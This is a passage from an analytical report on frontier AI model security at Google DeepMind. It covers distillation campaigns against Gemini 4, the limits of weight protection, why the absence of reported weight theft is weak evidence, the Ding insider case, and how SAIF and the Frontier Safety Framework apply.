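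Chinese AI firms were targeting Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon for distillation, and Google DeepMind was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further defences, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4*, added that Google DeepMind had seen a surge in unusual demand that resembled distillation. These reports all rely on The Information's unnamed sources. Google had not commented publicly, and the firms were not identified.

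China disputes that this is wrongdoing. After the American agencies' warning in September, its commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry said distillation is a common, neutral practice that American companies use too. Distillation is an ordinary technique, and Google sells tools for it. But Google objects to people distilling Gemini without permission, which its terms of service forbid.

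### Why protecting the weights does not stop distillation

Distillation uses only the answers that Google sells, so securing the weights doesn't prevent it, even if they are kept in a hardware enclave. A company could meet SL5 and still have its model's abilities copied this way, unless it stopped selling answers.

Google has to find the copiers among its customers instead, which is difficult when they spread their requests across many accounts. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy software developer could easily reach. A limit strict enough to stop those accounts would also annoy many honest customers.

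Some copiers may not need accounts, because they can buy other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, noted that such purchases are much harder to prevent than direct attacks, which may be simple to stop. The customers who had those conversations may have been using the model normally.

Google's analysts argued that thieves who once had to break in can now use legitimate access to a model instead. This is only partly true for states. An imitation may lack the original's best abilities, and nobody can distil a model that its developer hasn't made available, so an intelligence service that wanted an unreleased model would still have to steal it. Better defences against distillation could make stealing weights more attractive by closing off the easier way to copy a model.

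### Why the lack of a reported theft proves little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights from any developer as of December 2025. Google said more specifically that in 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state groups it tracks. This is mildly reassuring because Google employs many people to look for such groups, but the statement covers only groups Google already tracks and attacks it noticed. It would not cover a new group, and it might not cover an employee whom a state had secretly recruited.

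Theft of weights is also easy to miss, because the original file stays where it was and works as before. Google can watch state hackers when they use Gemini as customers. In the February report, its analysts described groups from China, Iran and North Korea using Gemini to research targets, write code or prepare phishing messages, and Google disabled their accounts. Google would have no such record of a state running a stolen copy on its own computers.

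Even if Google discovered a theft, the public might not hear about it. Drummond called it an "unusual step" to share information about the 2009 attack so widely, and did not name the other companies affected. Google was still notifying them, so some may not have known they were targets. Disclosure rules have become stricter since, but European companies report stolen weights to a regulator, and California's law would probably not require companies to report a theft that had not yet hurt anyone.

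The absence of a reported theft is stronger evidence that none occurred when thefts are more likely to become public. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen a particular model, and that the public would learn of one in five such thefts. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimate from 20% to about 17%. If the public would learn of nine in ten, hearing nothing should lower it to about 2%. The first case seems closer to reality for a capable intelligence service.

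The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only people whom someone noticed. A careful state would not advertise to investors, as Ding did with his company, or send Google the enormous numbers of questions that distillers have to send.

### What the cases can show about SAIF and the FSF

The 2009 intrusion and Ding's main theft both happened before Google's frameworks existed, so neither tests them directly. Ding finished his first series of uploads on 2 May 2023, five weeks before Google launched SAIF and a year before Google DeepMind published the FSF. He made the December uploads after SAIF's launch, and Google caught those within days. Google's monitoring might have improved, or Ding might have become careless. The indictment does not explain how Google detected the uploads.

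Ding's case tests some of the practices SAIF recommends, since Google already used them. Restricting access did not stop an employee who needed it for his job, and logs did not help until someone read them. SAIF's controls for model exfiltration have the same weakness. The case also supports Google DeepMind's decision to add insider risk teams at Security Level 2+, although it can't show whether those teams would have caught him.

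The FSF's security levels cover only weights, so Google DeepMind could meet every recommendation and still lose chip designs and software like those Ding took. The levels do not cover distillation either, so the campaigns against Gemini 4 are not evidence that Google has failed to meet them. SAIF does cover distillation, but the campaigns used thousands of accounts, which shows that its limits on each user's queries can achieve little alone.

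The distillation reports offer some support for Google DeepMind's claim that security is a collective problem. If The Information is right, stronger defences at OpenAI and Anthropic partly moved the copying to Google. A state trying to steal weights might switch targets in the same way, at least when several companies have similar models.
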